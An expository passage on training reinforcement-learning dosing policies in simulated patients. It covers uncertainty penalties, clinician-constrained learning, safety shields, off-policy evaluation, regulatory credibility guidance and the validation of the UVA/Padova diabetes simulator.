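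A penalty can work because, by the simulation lemma, the gap between a policy's simulated and real value is a sum of one-step errors along its simulated trajectory. If the penalty at every step is at least as large as the error there, the penalised score can't exceed the policy's real value, so a policy can't score well merely by exploiting model errors.

The toxicity example from the previous section shows what $\lambda$ does. The true net benefit of dose $x$ is $6x - 2x^3$, and the data cover doses from 0.5 to 1. Suppose a researcher models harm with both the tangent line and the quadratic curve, averages their predictions, and uses half their difference as $u$.

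| $\lambda$ | Dose chosen | True net benefit |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.33 | 3.26 |
| 1 | 1.04 | 3.99 |
| 10 | 0.80 | 3.78 |

The best possible result is 4.00, at a dose of 1. Without a penalty, the policy chooses too high a dose. With $\lambda = 1$ it is almost perfect, and with $\lambda = 10$ it stays so close to the middle of the data that its dose is too low. We can check the policy against the best dose in this example, but a researcher with only patient records would have to guess $\lambda$.

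The method fails if the models share an error. Suppose the researcher uses two straight lines instead, the tangent and the least-squares fit. At twice the standard dose, they predict net benefits of 6.94 and 6.75, but the true value is −4. Because the predictions are so close, the penalty is tiny, and $\lambda$ would have to be about 70 before the policy stopped choosing the maximum dose. Models trained on the same confounded records can also agree on a wrong treatment effect.

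These penalties have been applied to clinical problems since at least 2021, when Shiranthika's master's thesis, *Reinforcement Learning based control of Cancer Chemotherapy treatments*, combined MOPO with another cautious method to plan colon cancer doses from patient records. The thesis describes the result as a supportive tool for junior oncologists, but a comparison with past doses can't show whether patients would have done better.

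### Staying close to clinicians, and asking them

A policy can also avoid uncertain predictions by choosing only treatments that clinicians have used in similar patients. Batch-constrained Q-learning (BCQ) first estimates $b(a \mid s)$, the probability that a clinician would give treatment $a$ in state $s$. It then picks the treatment with the highest estimated value among those with

$$b(a \mid s) \ge \tau$$

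A high threshold $\tau$ keeps the policy close to current practice, and a low one lets in treatments with little data behind them. The threshold guards well against the "silver bullets" described earlier, which were treatments that looked good because the few patients who received them happened to do well. It doesn't help with confounding, because a common treatment can still look better or worse than it is. It also rules out any better treatment that clinicians have rarely tried.

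Qin and colleagues, at the University of Houston, built a system on BCQ that can also flag cases for an expert. Their digital twin predicts the patient's next state, and five neural networks separately estimate the value of each treatment. For each treatment, the software divides the standard deviation of the five estimates by the absolute value of their mean. It then takes the largest of these ratios and applies the tanh function, which keeps the result below 1. The system flags the case if the result is above 0.2.

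For example, if the five networks estimate a treatment's value at 8, 9, 10, 11 and 12, the ratio of the standard deviation to the mean is 0.16, and the software continues without flagging the case. If the estimates are 7, 8, 10, 12 and 13, the ratio is 0.25 and the software flags the case. The software tests every treatment, so disagreement about one that nobody would choose can also trigger a question. The ratio can also become very large when the mean is close to zero, even if the estimates are close together.

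In a synthetic simulator with ten patient variables and five treatments, the system queried an expert at 13% of steps, compared with 15% for a standard Q-learning network in the same setup. Partway through, the researchers made new patients about 22 years older to imitate a change in the hospital's population. They compared the running systems on number of queries, speed and rule violations, but not on patient outcomes, so the comparison doesn't show whether the system queried the expert about the right cases. The system also never queries the expert when all five networks agree on the same mistake.

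The software normally collects uncertain cases into a batch, then selects a varied set for the expert. This saves the expert's time and provides useful training data, but the answer may come too late for the patient whose case prompted the question. The exception is critically low oxygen, which triggers an expert query and a switch to a more conservative treatment.

### Hard limits and checks during treatment

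Hard limits apply whatever the policy has learned. The Houston system checks each recommendation against permitted ranges for vital signs and a list of drug conflicts. In the offline comparison, all five algorithms passed these checks at 99.9% of steps, including one whose average return was less than half of the others'. Passing the checks is therefore weak evidence that the treatment is good.

A limit also depends on the accuracy of the measurement it uses. In the prostate simulator, treatment must restart when PSA returns to its pretreatment level. With the noise that Xie and colleagues added, a tumour 20% above its starting size can give a PSA reading of 98% of the starting level. The rule then allows the break from treatment to continue even though the patient's cancer has already progressed.

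In *Safety Generalization Under Distribution Shift in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Kwon, Lamp and Feng (2026) tested whether policies trained to be safe on one patient stay safe on others. They used a diabetes simulator from the UVA/Padova family and eight "safe RL" algorithms, which maximise reward while keeping an expected safety cost below a limit. They trained a separate policy for each of three forms of diabetes treatment and three age groups, each on a single virtual patient. They then tested every policy for seven simulated days on nine patients that were not used to train it.

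Seven of the eight algorithms kept their training patients' glucose in the safe range of 70 to 180 mg/dL for 83% to 89% of the time. On new patients, all seven fell below 80%. The average drop was about 10 percentage points, or roughly two and a half more hours a day outside the safe range. The eighth algorithm stayed below 40% in both settings. Training on one patient is a harsh test, and training on varied patients might have narrowed the gap. But meeting a safety limit in the training simulator was little guarantee of meeting it with new patients.

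Kwon and colleagues then added a shield, which checks each recommendation before it reaches the patient. A neural network predicts the patient's glucose over the next two hours for several of the policy's preferred insulin doses, each combined with different meals. The network adapts to the patient by weighting learned glucose patterns to match recent readings. If the network predicts that an option would take glucose below 80 or too high, the shield makes the policy less likely to choose it. A fixed rule blocks insulin and gives carbohydrate when glucose is below 60. The predictive check pauses between 60 and 80 because small errors in that range caused repeated, unnecessary corrections.

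For the seven competent algorithms, the shield added about 6 points of time in range on average, recovering a little over half of the loss. The largest gains, about 14 points, came from two algorithms in type 2 diabetes with an insulin pump. Without a pump, the shield made glucose more variable under three algorithms, even though time in range improved slightly.

A simpler shield with fixed rules often did worse than no shield. It corrected high glucose so aggressively that glucose fell too low, then recommended food, which raised it again. The fixed rules could beat the predictive shield when the policy was very poor, because the predictive shield only adjusts the policy's preferences and can't help much if they are all bad.

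Under the predictive shield's guarantee, if the predictor overestimates glucose by more than 10 mg/dL with probability at most $\alpha$, an action that passes the 80 mg/dL threshold should keep glucose above 70 with probability at least $1-\alpha$. The protection is weaker when the policy chooses among several actions, because an overestimate for any dangerous action can let it pass. If the policy is considering ten dangerous actions and $\alpha$ is 1%, the chance that at least one passes can be as high as 10%, and the policy will then tend to choose it. The shield also only discourages actions that fail the threshold, so the policy can still pick one. Kwon and colleagues add that an unannounced meal or acute stress may invalidate the predictions. They ran all their tests in the simulator that generated the predictor's training data.

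### Updating the twin during treatment

Updating the simulator is meant to reduce its error, while the other methods limit the harm that error causes. Bayesian updating, described earlier, does this for one patient's parameters. The Houston system updates a twin that is a neural network. After every 20 new expert-labelled cases, it briefly retrains only the twin's last layers and averages the new parameters with the old ones so that a few odd cases can't change the model abruptly.

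Updating can still leave errors undetected, because the new data come only from treatments that the policy chooses. *Exploration & Experimentation with a Misspecified Simulator* (Parikh, Levin-Konigsberg and colleagues, 2026) analyses this problem for businesses that manage many similar units, such as shops or vending machines. If a shop sells out every day, its sales show that it did not order too much, but not how much more it could have sold. If an option that the policy never uses gradually becomes the best one, updating on the policy's own data may never reveal the change.

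If a treatment that the policy never gives improves by 0.1 points a month relative to the one it does give, the total loss is 7.8 points after one year and 30 after two, roughly four times as much. Equations can help because a clearance measured at one dose also predicts exposure at another, but only if the equations have the right form.

Parikh and colleagues compare passive updating with experiments that randomly assign other actions to a sample of units for a limited time. In their vending-machine simulation, experiments did best in most scenarios when stocking mistakes were expensive and demand had shifted at many machines. If nothing has changed, trying a worse option brings a loss and no benefit. In medicine, such an experiment means giving some patients a treatment that the model predicts is worse, so it would need the safeguards of a clinical trial.

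This problem is especially awkward in adaptive therapy, where the data constrain the growth rate of resistant cells least when treatment is working best. That rate helps determine whether the patient will relapse. Browning and colleagues show that PSA data carry very little information about it if treatment keeps the resistant population small; a resistant fraction one-tenth the size leaves about one-hundredth of the information. A schedule with long enough breaks could reveal the rate by letting resistant cells multiply, which is what the treatment is meant to prevent.

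## Testing a simulator and its policy before any patient is treated

Researchers can test a simulator by comparing it with patient data. They can test a policy by running it in other simulators or by estimating its value from the records of past patients. Several of these tests can show that a policy probably won't work in real patients, but none can prove that it will. The tests differ in which errors they can expose.

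### Predictive checks on held-out patients

Predictive checks compare a simulator's output with the records of held-out patients. Suppose a simulator gives a 90% range for the day-15 neutrophil count of each of 100 held-out patients. About 90 of the real counts should fall inside their ranges, give or take 3. If only 75 do, chance is a very unlikely explanation. The simulator probably leaves out some variability, or its parameters don't suit these patients.

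The check should cover whatever the reward depends on. In the paclitaxel study, a simulator that predicts the average count well could still lead to a poor policy if it gets the share of patients at grade 4 wrong.

Adaptive dosing complicates the comparison. If clinicians cut the dose whenever a patient's count fell too far, replaying the recorded doses would give reduced doses to some simulated patients whose counts never fell. Modellers can avoid this by simulating the clinicians' dosing rule, so that each simulated patient's dose depends on their own simulated count.

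The source of the held-out patients also matters. *Machine Learning for Warfarin Therapy* (Fülöp, Tóth and colleagues, 2025) reviews a model that predicts doses of warfarin, a drug that prevents blood clots. In internal validation, the model's average error was 1.0 mg, compared with 1.3 mg for physicians, but in external validation both had an error of 1.8 mg.

Even a simulator that passes tests on patients from several hospitals can be wrong about the effect of treatment. In the invented example of confounding given earlier, the simulator's death rates of 14% on the low dose and 36.5% on the high dose matched the held-out records, even though the high dose was better.

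### Refuting causal predictions with patient records

Cornish, Taufiq and colleagues (2023), in *Causal Falsification of Digital Twins*, ask what patient records can show about a twin when clinicians may have acted on unrecorded information. They call a twin "interventionally correct" if, for every sequence of treatments, it predicts the distribution of outcomes that real patients would have. Even an infinite number of records can't establish this for a given sequence unless every patient received it, because the records don't show how patients who were treated differently would have responded.

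Researchers can avoid the problem by assuming no unmeasured confounding, the exchangeability condition described earlier. Cornish and colleagues doubt that this assumption holds for most datasets, so they look for predictions that must be wrong whether or not it does.

Their method starts from a result that the economist Charles Manski published in 1990. Let $p$ be the share of patients who received treatment $a$, let $\bar y$ be their average outcome, and suppose that every outcome lies between $y_{lo}$ and $y_{up}$. The average outcome if everyone received $a$ must then satisfy

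$$p\,\bar y + (1-p)\,y_{lo} \;\le\; \mathbb{E}[Y(a)] \;\le\; p\,\bar y + (1-p)\,y_{up}$$

In the confounding example, 500 of the 1,000 patients received the low dose and 70 of them died. If everyone had received that dose, the death rate would have been between 7%, if none of the other 500 had died, and 57%, if all of them had. The records therefore rule out any twin that predicts 60%, however strong the confounding, but they don't rule out the twin that predicts 14%, although the true figure is 30%.

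The range becomes very wide for long treatments, because few patients receive any one sequence. If only 1 patient in 1,024 receives a sequence, the range covers 99.9% of all possible values. Cornish and colleagues narrow the range by looking at subgroups whose condition developed in a particular way and in which clinicians nearly always chose the same treatment. If a patient left the treatment sequence early, the outcome of completing it is unknown. The method keeps such patients if their readings fitted the subgroup until then, and assumes the most extreme possible outcome.

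They applied the method to the Pulse Physiology Engine, an open-source simulator of human physiology, using the records of 11,677 sepsis patients from MIMIC-III. They used 5% of the records to choose which predictions to test and the rest to test them. The treatments were 25 combinations of fluids and vasopressors, given hourly over the first four hours in intensive care. After correcting for running 1,442 tests, they found wrong predictions for 10 of 14 physiological quantities. Predictions failed 24 of 94 tests for chloride, 21 of 94 for sodium and 13 of 94 for potassium. Pulse consistently predicted too little chloride and too much sodium.

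Comparing the twin's predictions directly with the records could have been misleading. In one pair of blood bicarbonate examples, the predictions were closer to the records in the case that the method refuted than in the case that it didn't.

The test is conservative and will miss many errors. Cornish and colleagues cut off each reading at the 20th and 80th percentiles to keep the range of possible outcomes finite. They therefore couldn't detect errors that affect only very high or very low readings, which are often the dangerous ones. A policy developer could still use the results to decide which of a twin's outputs to keep out of the reward.

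### Comparing dose response with randomised trials

A randomised trial assigns doses by chance, so sicker patients are no more likely to get the high dose. It can therefore reveal errors that patient records cannot rule out. If a trial gave each dose in the confounding example to 500 patients, we would expect about 150 deaths on the low dose and 113 on the high dose, a reduction of 7.5 percentage points in the death rate (95% confidence interval roughly 2 to 13). The confounded simulator predicts a rise of 22.5 points, so the trial would clearly refute that prediction.

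The trial has to cover the doses that the policy can choose. In the earlier toxicity example, the simulator modeled harm as a straight line fitted to doses between 0.5 and 1 times the standard dose. A trial comparing the two ends of that range would find a difference in harm of 1.75. The line predicts 1.69, so the simulator would pass, but at 1.5 times the standard dose, the true harm is twice what the line predicts.

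Matching the results of a fixed-dose trial isn't enough to validate a simulator for an adaptive policy. The trial measures the average effect of each dose, but the policy depends on predictions about which patients need a different dose and when. Trials that randomise patients again at each decision can test more of these predictions.

### Scoring the policy in a different simulator

A high score in the training simulator is weak evidence that a policy will work in patients, because the policy may have learned to exploit the simulator's errors. A low score is more informative, since a policy that fails under the equations it trained on is unlikely to do well in patients. Testing on new virtual patients generated from the same equations can show that a policy is overfit to the training patients, but it can't show that the equations are wrong.

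A better test uses a simulator with different equations, fitted to different patients. Both differences matter because two sets of equations fitted to the same confounded records can contain the same wrong treatment effect, and fitting the same equations to another hospital's data doesn't correct errors in their form. The test of *EHR-MPC* used a later checkpoint of its own twin, which had the same equations, fitted to the same patients.

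The table compares two simulators of the toxicity example, both fitted to doses between 0.5 and 1. One models harm with the straight line and the other with the quadratic curve.

| Dose | Net benefit, straight line | Net benefit, quadratic | True net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 3.79 | 3.78 | 3.78 |
| 1.0 | 4.31 | 4.03 | 4.00 |
| 1.2 | 4.84 | 3.93 | 3.74 |
| 1.5 | 5.63 | 3.09 | 2.25 |
| 2.0 | 6.94 | −0.09 | −4.00 |

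The two simulators never differ by more than 0.28 within the range of the data, but they rank eight of the ten possible pairs of doses in opposite orders. Someone without the last column couldn't tell which simulator was right, but could see that the best dose depends on the assumed shape of the toxicity curve, which the data don't determine.

Comparing policies' rankings across simulators is usually better than comparing their scores. One simulator may have sicker patients than another, or a stricter definition of progression, and this can lower every policy's score without changing which policy is best.

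Agreement between simulators is weaker evidence than disagreement. If the second simulator had also used a straight line, both would have wrongly ranked the double dose first. The prostate cancer policy, for example, still needs to be tested in the kind of tumour described earlier, in which abiraterone slows the growth of resistant cells.

Simulators that penalise uncertain predictions can rank policies poorly, even if they are useful for training them. Amad and van der Schaar tested the penalised simulator MOPO on six control tasks. The correlation between its ranking of the policies and the true ranking ranged from −0.51 to 0.62.

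### Looking for decisions without data

Researchers can also check directly whether a policy goes beyond the data. They run it in the simulator, list every state it reaches and every dose it gives there, and count how many recorded patients in a similar state received a similar dose. Clinicians have to help decide what counts as similar, because two patients with the same neutrophil count are not very similar if one is recovering and the other is getting worse.

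The results need to cover whole courses of treatment as well as single decisions. If 95% of a policy's decisions have enough similar patients behind them, and the other 5% are spread at random, then about 40% of ten-decision courses contain at least one decision without enough similar patients. Everything the simulator predicts after that decision depends on an extrapolation. Clinicians can use this check to choose which simulated courses to examine first, although it doesn't show that the extrapolation is wrong.

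### Estimating a policy's value from patient records

Off-policy evaluation doesn't need a simulator. It estimates what would have happened under the new policy from the records of patients whom clinicians treated in their own way. The most direct method, importance sampling, looks for patients who happened to receive the treatment that the policy would have chosen. It gives more weight to those whose treatment was less likely under the clinicians. For patient $i$ with $T$ decisions, the weight is

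$$w_i = \prod_{t=1}^{T} \frac{\pi(a_{it} \mid s_{it})}{b(a_{it} \mid s_{it})}$$

where $\pi(a \mid s)$ is the probability that the policy gives treatment $a$ in state $s$, and $b(a \mid s)$ is the probability that a clinician does. With $n$ patients and returns $G_i$, the estimated value is

$$\hat J_{IS} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i\,G_i$$

If the policy is deterministic and clinicians agree with it half the time at each of ten decisions, only 1 record in 1,024 matches the policy throughout. A database of 10,000 patients then contains about ten usable records, each with a weight of 1,024, and the rest have a weight of zero.

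Ten records give a very unreliable estimate. Let the return be 1 for a patient who survives and 0 for one who dies. If 13 survivors happen to match the policy, the estimated survival rate is 13 × 1,024 / 10,000, or 133%. Weighted importance sampling prevents such impossible results by dividing by the sum of the weights:

$$\hat J_{WIS} = \frac{\sum_i w_i\,G_i}{\sum_i w_i}$$

This version introduces a small bias but usually varies much less. Its estimate is still imprecise when few patients match. If 8 of 10 matching patients survive, the estimate is 80%, with a 95% confidence interval from 44% to 97%.

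The next table shows how many of 10,000 records match a policy at every decision. The columns for 6 and 65 decisions correspond to the paclitaxel and prostate cancer simulations.

| Clinicians match the policy at each decision | 6 decisions | 10 decisions | 65 decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% of the time | 156 | 10 | 0 |
| 80% | 2,621 | 1,074 | 0 |
| 90% | 5,314 | 3,487 | 11 |
| 95% | 7,351 | 5,987 | 357 |

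Importance sampling therefore works best for policies that hardly differ from current practice. Researchers can check for the problem by calculating the effective sample size, $(\sum_i w_i)^2 / \sum_i w_i^2$, which is about ten in the example above.

Researchers also have to estimate $b$, because nobody knows it. If the true probability is 0.5 at every decision and the estimate is 0.45, the weight after ten decisions is nearly three times its correct value. The weighted version cancels this error only if it is the same for every patient.

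### Fitted Q-evaluation and doubly robust estimates

Fitted Q-evaluation makes better use of partial matches. Instead of looking for complete courses of treatment, it learns from single steps, each consisting of a state $s$, a dose $a$, a reward $r$ and the next state $s'$. It repeatedly fits a function $Q$ to the records:

$$Q_{k+1} = \arg\min_{Q} \sum_{(s,a,r,s')} \big[\,r + \gamma\,Q_k(s',\pi(s')) - Q(s,a)\,\big]^2$$

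This resembles Q-learning, except that it values the next state using the policy's choice there, $\pi(s')$, instead of the best choice. Averaging $Q(s_0,\pi(s_0))$ over the patients' starting states $s_0$ gives the policy's estimated value. In the example, 10,000 patients provide 100,000 steps, and the action taken matches the policy's choice in about half of those steps.

Fitted Q-evaluation, like a simulator, has to extrapolate when few similar patients received the policy's dose. Amad and van der Schaar suggest that the resulting errors tend to cancel when researchers compare two policies. This is plausible if both policies depart from the data in similar ways, but not if one stays close to standard care and the other doesn't. In their six control tasks, the rankings from fitted Q-evaluation had correlations of 0.76 to 0.94 with the true rankings, but the data came from running every candidate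 policy, as in their cancer experiment.

Doubly robust estimators start from a fitted function and use importance weights to correct it. They work backwards from the last decision:

$$\hat V^{DR}_t = \hat V(s_t) + \frac{\pi(a_t \mid s_t)}{b(a_t \mid s_t)}\Big[\,r_t + \gamma\,\hat V^{DR}_{t+1} - \hat Q(s_t,a_t)\Big]$$

Here $\hat Q$ is the fitted function, $\hat V(s)$ is its average over the doses the policy might give in state $s$, and the estimate after the last decision is zero. The policy's estimated value is the average of $\hat V^{DR}_1$ over all patients.

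Suppose there is only one decision, the policy always gives the high dose, and clinicians gave it to half of patients at random. The fitted function predicts 90% survival on that dose, but only 80% of the patients who received it survived. Each patient who received it has a weight of 2, so their average correction is 2 × (0.8 − 0.9) = −0.2. The other half have a weight of zero, so the average correction over all patients is −0.1, which lowers the estimate from 90% to 80%.

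The estimate is called "doubly robust" because it is right on average if either the fitted function or the clinicians' probabilities are right. But over ten decisions, the correction at the last step can again have a weight of 1,024, so the noise it adds may outweigh the error it removes.

All of these estimators assume no unmeasured confounding. In the invented database without severity, clinicians gave the low dose to 500 of the 1,000 patients. Importance sampling doubles the weight of those 500 and estimates a 14% death rate if everyone received the low dose. Fitted Q-evaluation and the doubly robust method also give 14%, but the true rate is 30%. If the simulator contains the same confounding, off-policy evaluation will agree with it, and the agreement may look like independent confirmation.

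### When data preparation hides a bad policy

Off-policy evaluation also depends on how researchers prepare the records. Clinicians take measurements and change treatments at irregular times, but most RL software is designed for evenly spaced decisions. Researchers therefore often average the data into equal time intervals, or bins. Frost and colleagues found that 43 of the 50 offline studies they reviewed used data resampled to regular intervals.

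Grouping patient records into time bins can reverse the apparent order of cause and effect. Suppose a patient's glucose is high at 1:00 pm, a clinician raises the insulin rate at 1:14, and the bin runs from noon to 4:00 pm. Researchers pair the doses in each bin with the readings from the previous bin so that the policy can't see the results of a dose before choosing it. The 1:00 reading then appears only in the next observation, after the insulin increase, so the extra insulin seems to have raised the glucose. Frost and colleagues examined the records of 12,238 intensive-care patients on insulin infusions and found this reversal in more than 70% of the cases where a clinician had responded to an abnormal reading.

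They then ran a simulated trial to see how binning affects a policy. They modified the UVA/Padova diabetes simulator so that the time between insulin decisions varied randomly from 10 minutes to two hours. A moderately good policy stood in for the clinician and generated 10 million steps of records from 18 virtual patients. They trained three offline algorithms on four versions of these records: unprocessed, divided into ten-minute decisions, averaged into two-hour bins, and averaged into four-hour bins. One algorithm imitates the clinician's decisions, and the other two are designed to improve on them.

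Finally, they ran the learned policies on six new virtual patients with irregular decision times. The two more ambitious algorithms clearly outperformed the simulated clinician when trained on unprocessed records. Every policy trained on four-hour bins did worse than the clinician, and up to 60% worse than policies trained on unprocessed records.

This loss didn't show up in the retrospective estimates. On binned data, fitted Q-evaluation predicted returns 1.5 to 3 times as high as the policies achieved. Its estimates were reasonably accurate on unprocessed records and fairly accurate on the ten-minute data. The policies trained on the ten-minute data were still worse, so an accurate estimate doesn't mean the policy is good.

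The size of the loss may differ in hospitals, because clinicians check deteriorating patients sooner instead of acting at random times, and because hospitals track far more variables than the simulator. But the mechanism isn't specific to diabetes. If a policy is evaluated on the same distorted records used to train it, whatever it learned from the distortion will tend to score well. Frost and colleagues recommend keeping the original timing of decisions, which RL methods for irregular intervals can handle.

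### The warfarin analysis

*Optimizing warfarin dosing for patients with atrial fibrillation using machine learning* (Petch, Nelson and colleagues, 2024) avoided the shortage of matching records by comparing clinics instead of complete courses of treatment. Atrial fibrillation is an irregular heartbeat that can cause strokes. Warfarin lowers this risk, but too much causes bleeding. Clinicians adjust the dose using the international normalised ratio (INR), a measure of how slowly the blood clots, and aim for a value between 2 and 3.

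The researchers used batch-constrained Q-learning to train a policy on data from 22,502 patients in three drug trials, without a simulator. They tested it on data from 5,730 patients in a fourth trial. For each of 903 clinics in that trial, they measured how closely the doses matched the policy's advice, adjusting for differences between patients, clinics and countries. For every 10% increase in agreement, patients' time in the target range was 6.78% higher, and the rate of strokes, other dangerous clots and major bleeding was 11% lower (95% confidence interval 2% to 19%).

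This is encouraging, but it doesn't show that following the policy would help patients. The trials randomly assigned patients to warfarin or a newer drug, but clinicians chose the warfarin doses, so the comparison between doses is observational.

Good control can also cause agreement. Petch and colleagues compared their policy with a simple published rule that leaves the dose alone when the INR is between 2 and 3. Suppose clinicians follow the rule 90% of the time when the INR is in range and 40% of the time when it isn't. A clinic whose patients are in range 50% of the time will have 65% agreement, and one whose patients are in range 70% of the time will have 75%. The second clinic has both better control and higher agreement, even if the only difference is that its patients are easier to treat.

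Clinics that follow good dosing advice may also provide better care in general. To test whether this explained the result, Petch and colleagues looked at 9,467 patients in the same trial who took dabigatran, which doesn't need INR-guided dosing. If it did, these patients should also have done better at clinics with high agreement. Their event rate was 4% lower for each 10% increase in agreement, which was not statistically significant. This is useful evidence, but it doesn't rule out better general care, because the difference between this 4% and the 11% in the main result could easily be due to chance.

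The simple rule did about as well as the learned policy. A 10% increase in agreement with the rule was associated with 6.10% more time in range and 10% fewer events. Yet the two recommend quite different doses. When the INR was below 1.5, the learned policy recommended raising the dose by more than 20% in 63% of cases, whereas the rule never changes the dose by more than 15%. The test may mostly reflect what they have in common, such as adjusting the dose when the INR is out of range. It can't establish whether the learned policy's larger changes are safe.

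Petch and colleagues call for a randomised trial before anyone adopts the policy. Prospective evidence is also scarce in the wider warfarin literature. Of the 14 recent machine-learning studies that Fülöp and colleagues reviewed, 11 were retrospective and only three reported any safety outcomes.

### What regulators ask of a model

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) already has a procedure for judging simulations that companies submit as evidence for medical devices, described in *Assessing the Credibility of Computational Modeling and Simulation in Medical Device Submissions* (2023). According to MedTech Intelligence's *FDA Publishes Final Guidance on Assessing Credibility of CM&S in Device Submissions*, the guidance includes recommendations for using V&V 40, a standard from the American Society of Mechanical Engineers. Under this approach, a model needs stronger evidence when a wrong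 decision based on it could do more harm.

*Assessing the credibility of computational modeling and simulation for medical devices* (Pathmanathan, 2024) explains the main terms. Credibility is trust in a model's predictions, based on all the available evidence. It always applies to a particular context of use, meaning the role the model plays in answering a specific question. *Verification* checks whether the software solves its equations correctly. A simulator can pass this check even if the equations are wrong, so *validation* compares its results with the real world.

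The device guidance covers mechanistic models, such as drug equations, but not models learned purely from data. For hybrid models, it covers only the mechanistic part. It would therefore not cover a neural network that corrects a pharmacokinetic model, even if the network caused most of the simulator's errors.

The rules for drugs are broader. In January 2026, the International Council for Harmonisation, where regulators and drug companies agree on common standards, completed its principles for model-informed drug development. The FDA issued them in June as *M15 General Principles for Model-Informed Drug Development* (2026). They adapt some concepts from V&V 40 and explicitly cover agent-based models and machine learning.

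Under M15, a developer first states the question and the model's context of use. The developer then rates the model's influence on the decision and the consequences of a wrong decision as low, medium or high. Together, these ratings determine the model risk, and a higher risk calls for more thorough evaluation. If a company wanted to use the givinostat policy in patients based on simulations alone, the model's influence would be high because there would be no other evidence. The consequences of a wrong decision would presumably also be high, since the drug can cause severe toxicity.

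The FDA recommends writing the analysis plan in advance, testing how much the results depend on the model's assumptions, and including uncertainty about parameters and assumptions in the simulations. It also encourages validation on independent data, which it says can be essential for some uses. The guidance is not legally binding and sets no numerical pass mark.

These requirements are sensible for a simulator, but they are not enough for a policy trained inside it. A company that simulates three planned doses can validate the model at those doses. RL, however, searches through thousands of dose sequences and may exploit the model's errors, and M15's recommendations on model evaluation don't include a test for this. A developer could define the context of use as every state and dose the policy can reach, then repeat the validation on those it reaches after training. There would still be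 no data to validate the model at doses nobody has received.

It is also unclear how the rules for the simulator fit with those for the policy. The FDA has drafted a separate framework for AI models in drug submissions, which RAPS, a professional society for regulatory specialists, describes as similarly based on risk and context of use. A neural-network policy trained on drug equations could need one assessment for the equations and another for the network. The model exploitation described earlier comes from the interaction between the two, so separate assessments could miss it.

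Policies that change during treatment are even harder to assess. The Bayesian carboplatin method trains a new policy for each patient after every cycle, so a regulator can't examine these policies beforehand. The regulator would have to judge the training procedure instead, including how it behaves when a patient's data don't fit the equations.

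## What happened when simulator-trained policies reached patients

Very few RL policies trained on simulated patients have been used to dose real people, and most of the evidence concerns insulin. Diabetes suits this research because a glucose sensor gives a reading every few minutes, so a bad dose shows up within hours. Researchers have also shared one simulator since 2008 and compared it directly with patients.

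### The UVA/Padova simulator

The Universities of Virginia and Padova built their simulator for type 1 diabetes, in which the body stops making insulin. *The UVA/PADOVA Type 1 Diabetes Simulator* (Dalla Man, Micheletto and colleagues, 2014) describes its parts. A meal passes through two compartments for the stomach and one for the gut, then enters the blood as glucose, and the liver adds more. The brain and red blood cells use glucose at a constant rate, while other tissues use more of it when insulin is high. Insulin from a pump passes through the tissue under the skin, so it acts with a delay. According to *In Silico Clinical Trials in Drug Development*, the software also simulates the errors of glucose sensors and insulin pumps.

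The simulator comes with 300 virtual patients: 100 adults, 100 adolescents and 100 children. In 2008, the developers had reliable parameter distributions only for adults without diabetes, so they estimated the first virtual patients with diabetes from those. They kept the spread of each distribution and changed some of the averages, for example by raising the liver's glucose output. They raised the adults' insulin sensitivity to create children and lowered it to create adolescents.

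The FDA accepted the simulator in January 2008 as a substitute for animal tests of insulin controllers. Developers used to test a new controller in animals and then in clinical trials. They can now use simulation instead of the animal tests, but clinical trials still follow (Cobelli, 2022, *The FDA Accepted Uva/Padova Type 1 Diabetes Simulator*). This is a sensible use of a simulator, because a controller that fails on virtual patients can be dropped before it takes up anyone's time or puts anyone at risk.

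RL researchers sometimes read more into the FDA's decision than it supports. *A Hybrid Closed-Loop Blood Glucose Control Algorithm with a Safety Limiter* mentions the decision when describing the simulator as having "extremely high clinical relevance and reliability", but that study used 20 virtual patients from Simglucose, an open-source re-implementation. Dalla Man and colleagues are more careful about their own software, noting that the FDA accepted the 2008 and 2013 versions for a single meal only and that simulating several meals would be unrealistic because the patients' parameters never change. Training a policy over days or weeks in either version goes well beyond what the FDA accepted.

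### The missing episodes of low blood sugar

Too much insulin can cause hypoglycaemia, or dangerously low glucose. *The university of Virginia/Padova type 1 diabetes simulator matches the glucose traces* (2014) reports that when researchers began testing automated insulin controllers in people, hypoglycaemia was far more common than in the 2008 simulator. A policy trained in that simulator would have been penalised too little for giving excess insulin.

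One cause was the form of an equation. In the 2008 version, insulin's effect on the tissues did not strengthen as glucose fell, but experiments in people with type 1 diabetes showed that it does. The 2013 version therefore calculates the tissues' glucose use as

$$U = \frac{\big[V_{m0} + V_{mx}\,X\,(1 + r_1\cdot \text{risk})\big]\,G_t}{K_{m0} + G_t}$$

Here $G_t$ is the amount of glucose in the tissues, $X$ is the action of insulin, and the other symbols except "risk" are patient parameters. The new risk term is zero while blood glucose is at or above the patient's usual level, grows as glucose falls below it, and stops growing at 60 mg/dL.

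The developers also lowered the virtual patients' average usual glucose from 140 to 120 mg/dL, which starts them closer to low glucose. They added glucagon, a hormone that raises glucose when it falls too far. They also began discarding virtual patients whose parameters looked implausible, including those furthest from the average. This removes physiologically impossible patients, but probably also some who resemble unusual real people, on whom a policy most needs testing.

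*In Silico Testing of Artificial Pancreas and New Type 1 Diabetes Treatments* (Visentin, 2016) compared both versions with 24 adults who had each eaten two dinners and two breakfasts in a clinical trial. For each of the 96 meals, Visentin gave all 100 virtual adults the same food and insulin as the real person and kept the one whose glucose curve best matched that person's.

| | Real patients | 2008 version | 2013 version |
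|---|---|---|---|
| Average glucose (mg/dL) | 156.9 | 155.9 | 157.3 |
| Episodes of high glucose | 72 | 61 | 67 |
| Episodes of low glucose | 37 | 19 | 32 |
| Time below 70 mg/dL | 4.0% | 2.5% | 6.2% |

The 2008 version of the simulator matched average glucose to within 1 mg/dL but missed almost half of the low episodes, so checking only the average would not have revealed the problem. The 2013 version comes much closer on the number of episodes. It still has fewer than the real patients, but it spends about 50% more time below 70 mg/dL, so its lows last too long on average. That error would push a policy towards caution, which is probably better than the opposite error.

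The comparison makes both versions look better than they are, because Visentin picked the best match from 100 virtual adults after seeing the real curve. The chosen adults often had little in common with the patients they matched. Their ratio of carbohydrate to insulin, which determines the dose for a meal, differed from the real one by 67% on average, although Visentin argues that many of the real ratios were poorly chosen. No single virtual adult could match both the dinner and breakfast curves of the same person. The test shows that the simulator can produce realistic curves, which is a much weaker result than showing that it can predict a particular patient's glucose.

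### From one meal to one day

The mismatch between dinner and breakfast suggested that something in the patients changed during the day. Visentin next fitted the 2013 equations to data from 47 people who ate three meals in sessions of about a day. A good fit required letting insulin sensitivity change during the day, as well as letting each meal be absorbed at its own speed.

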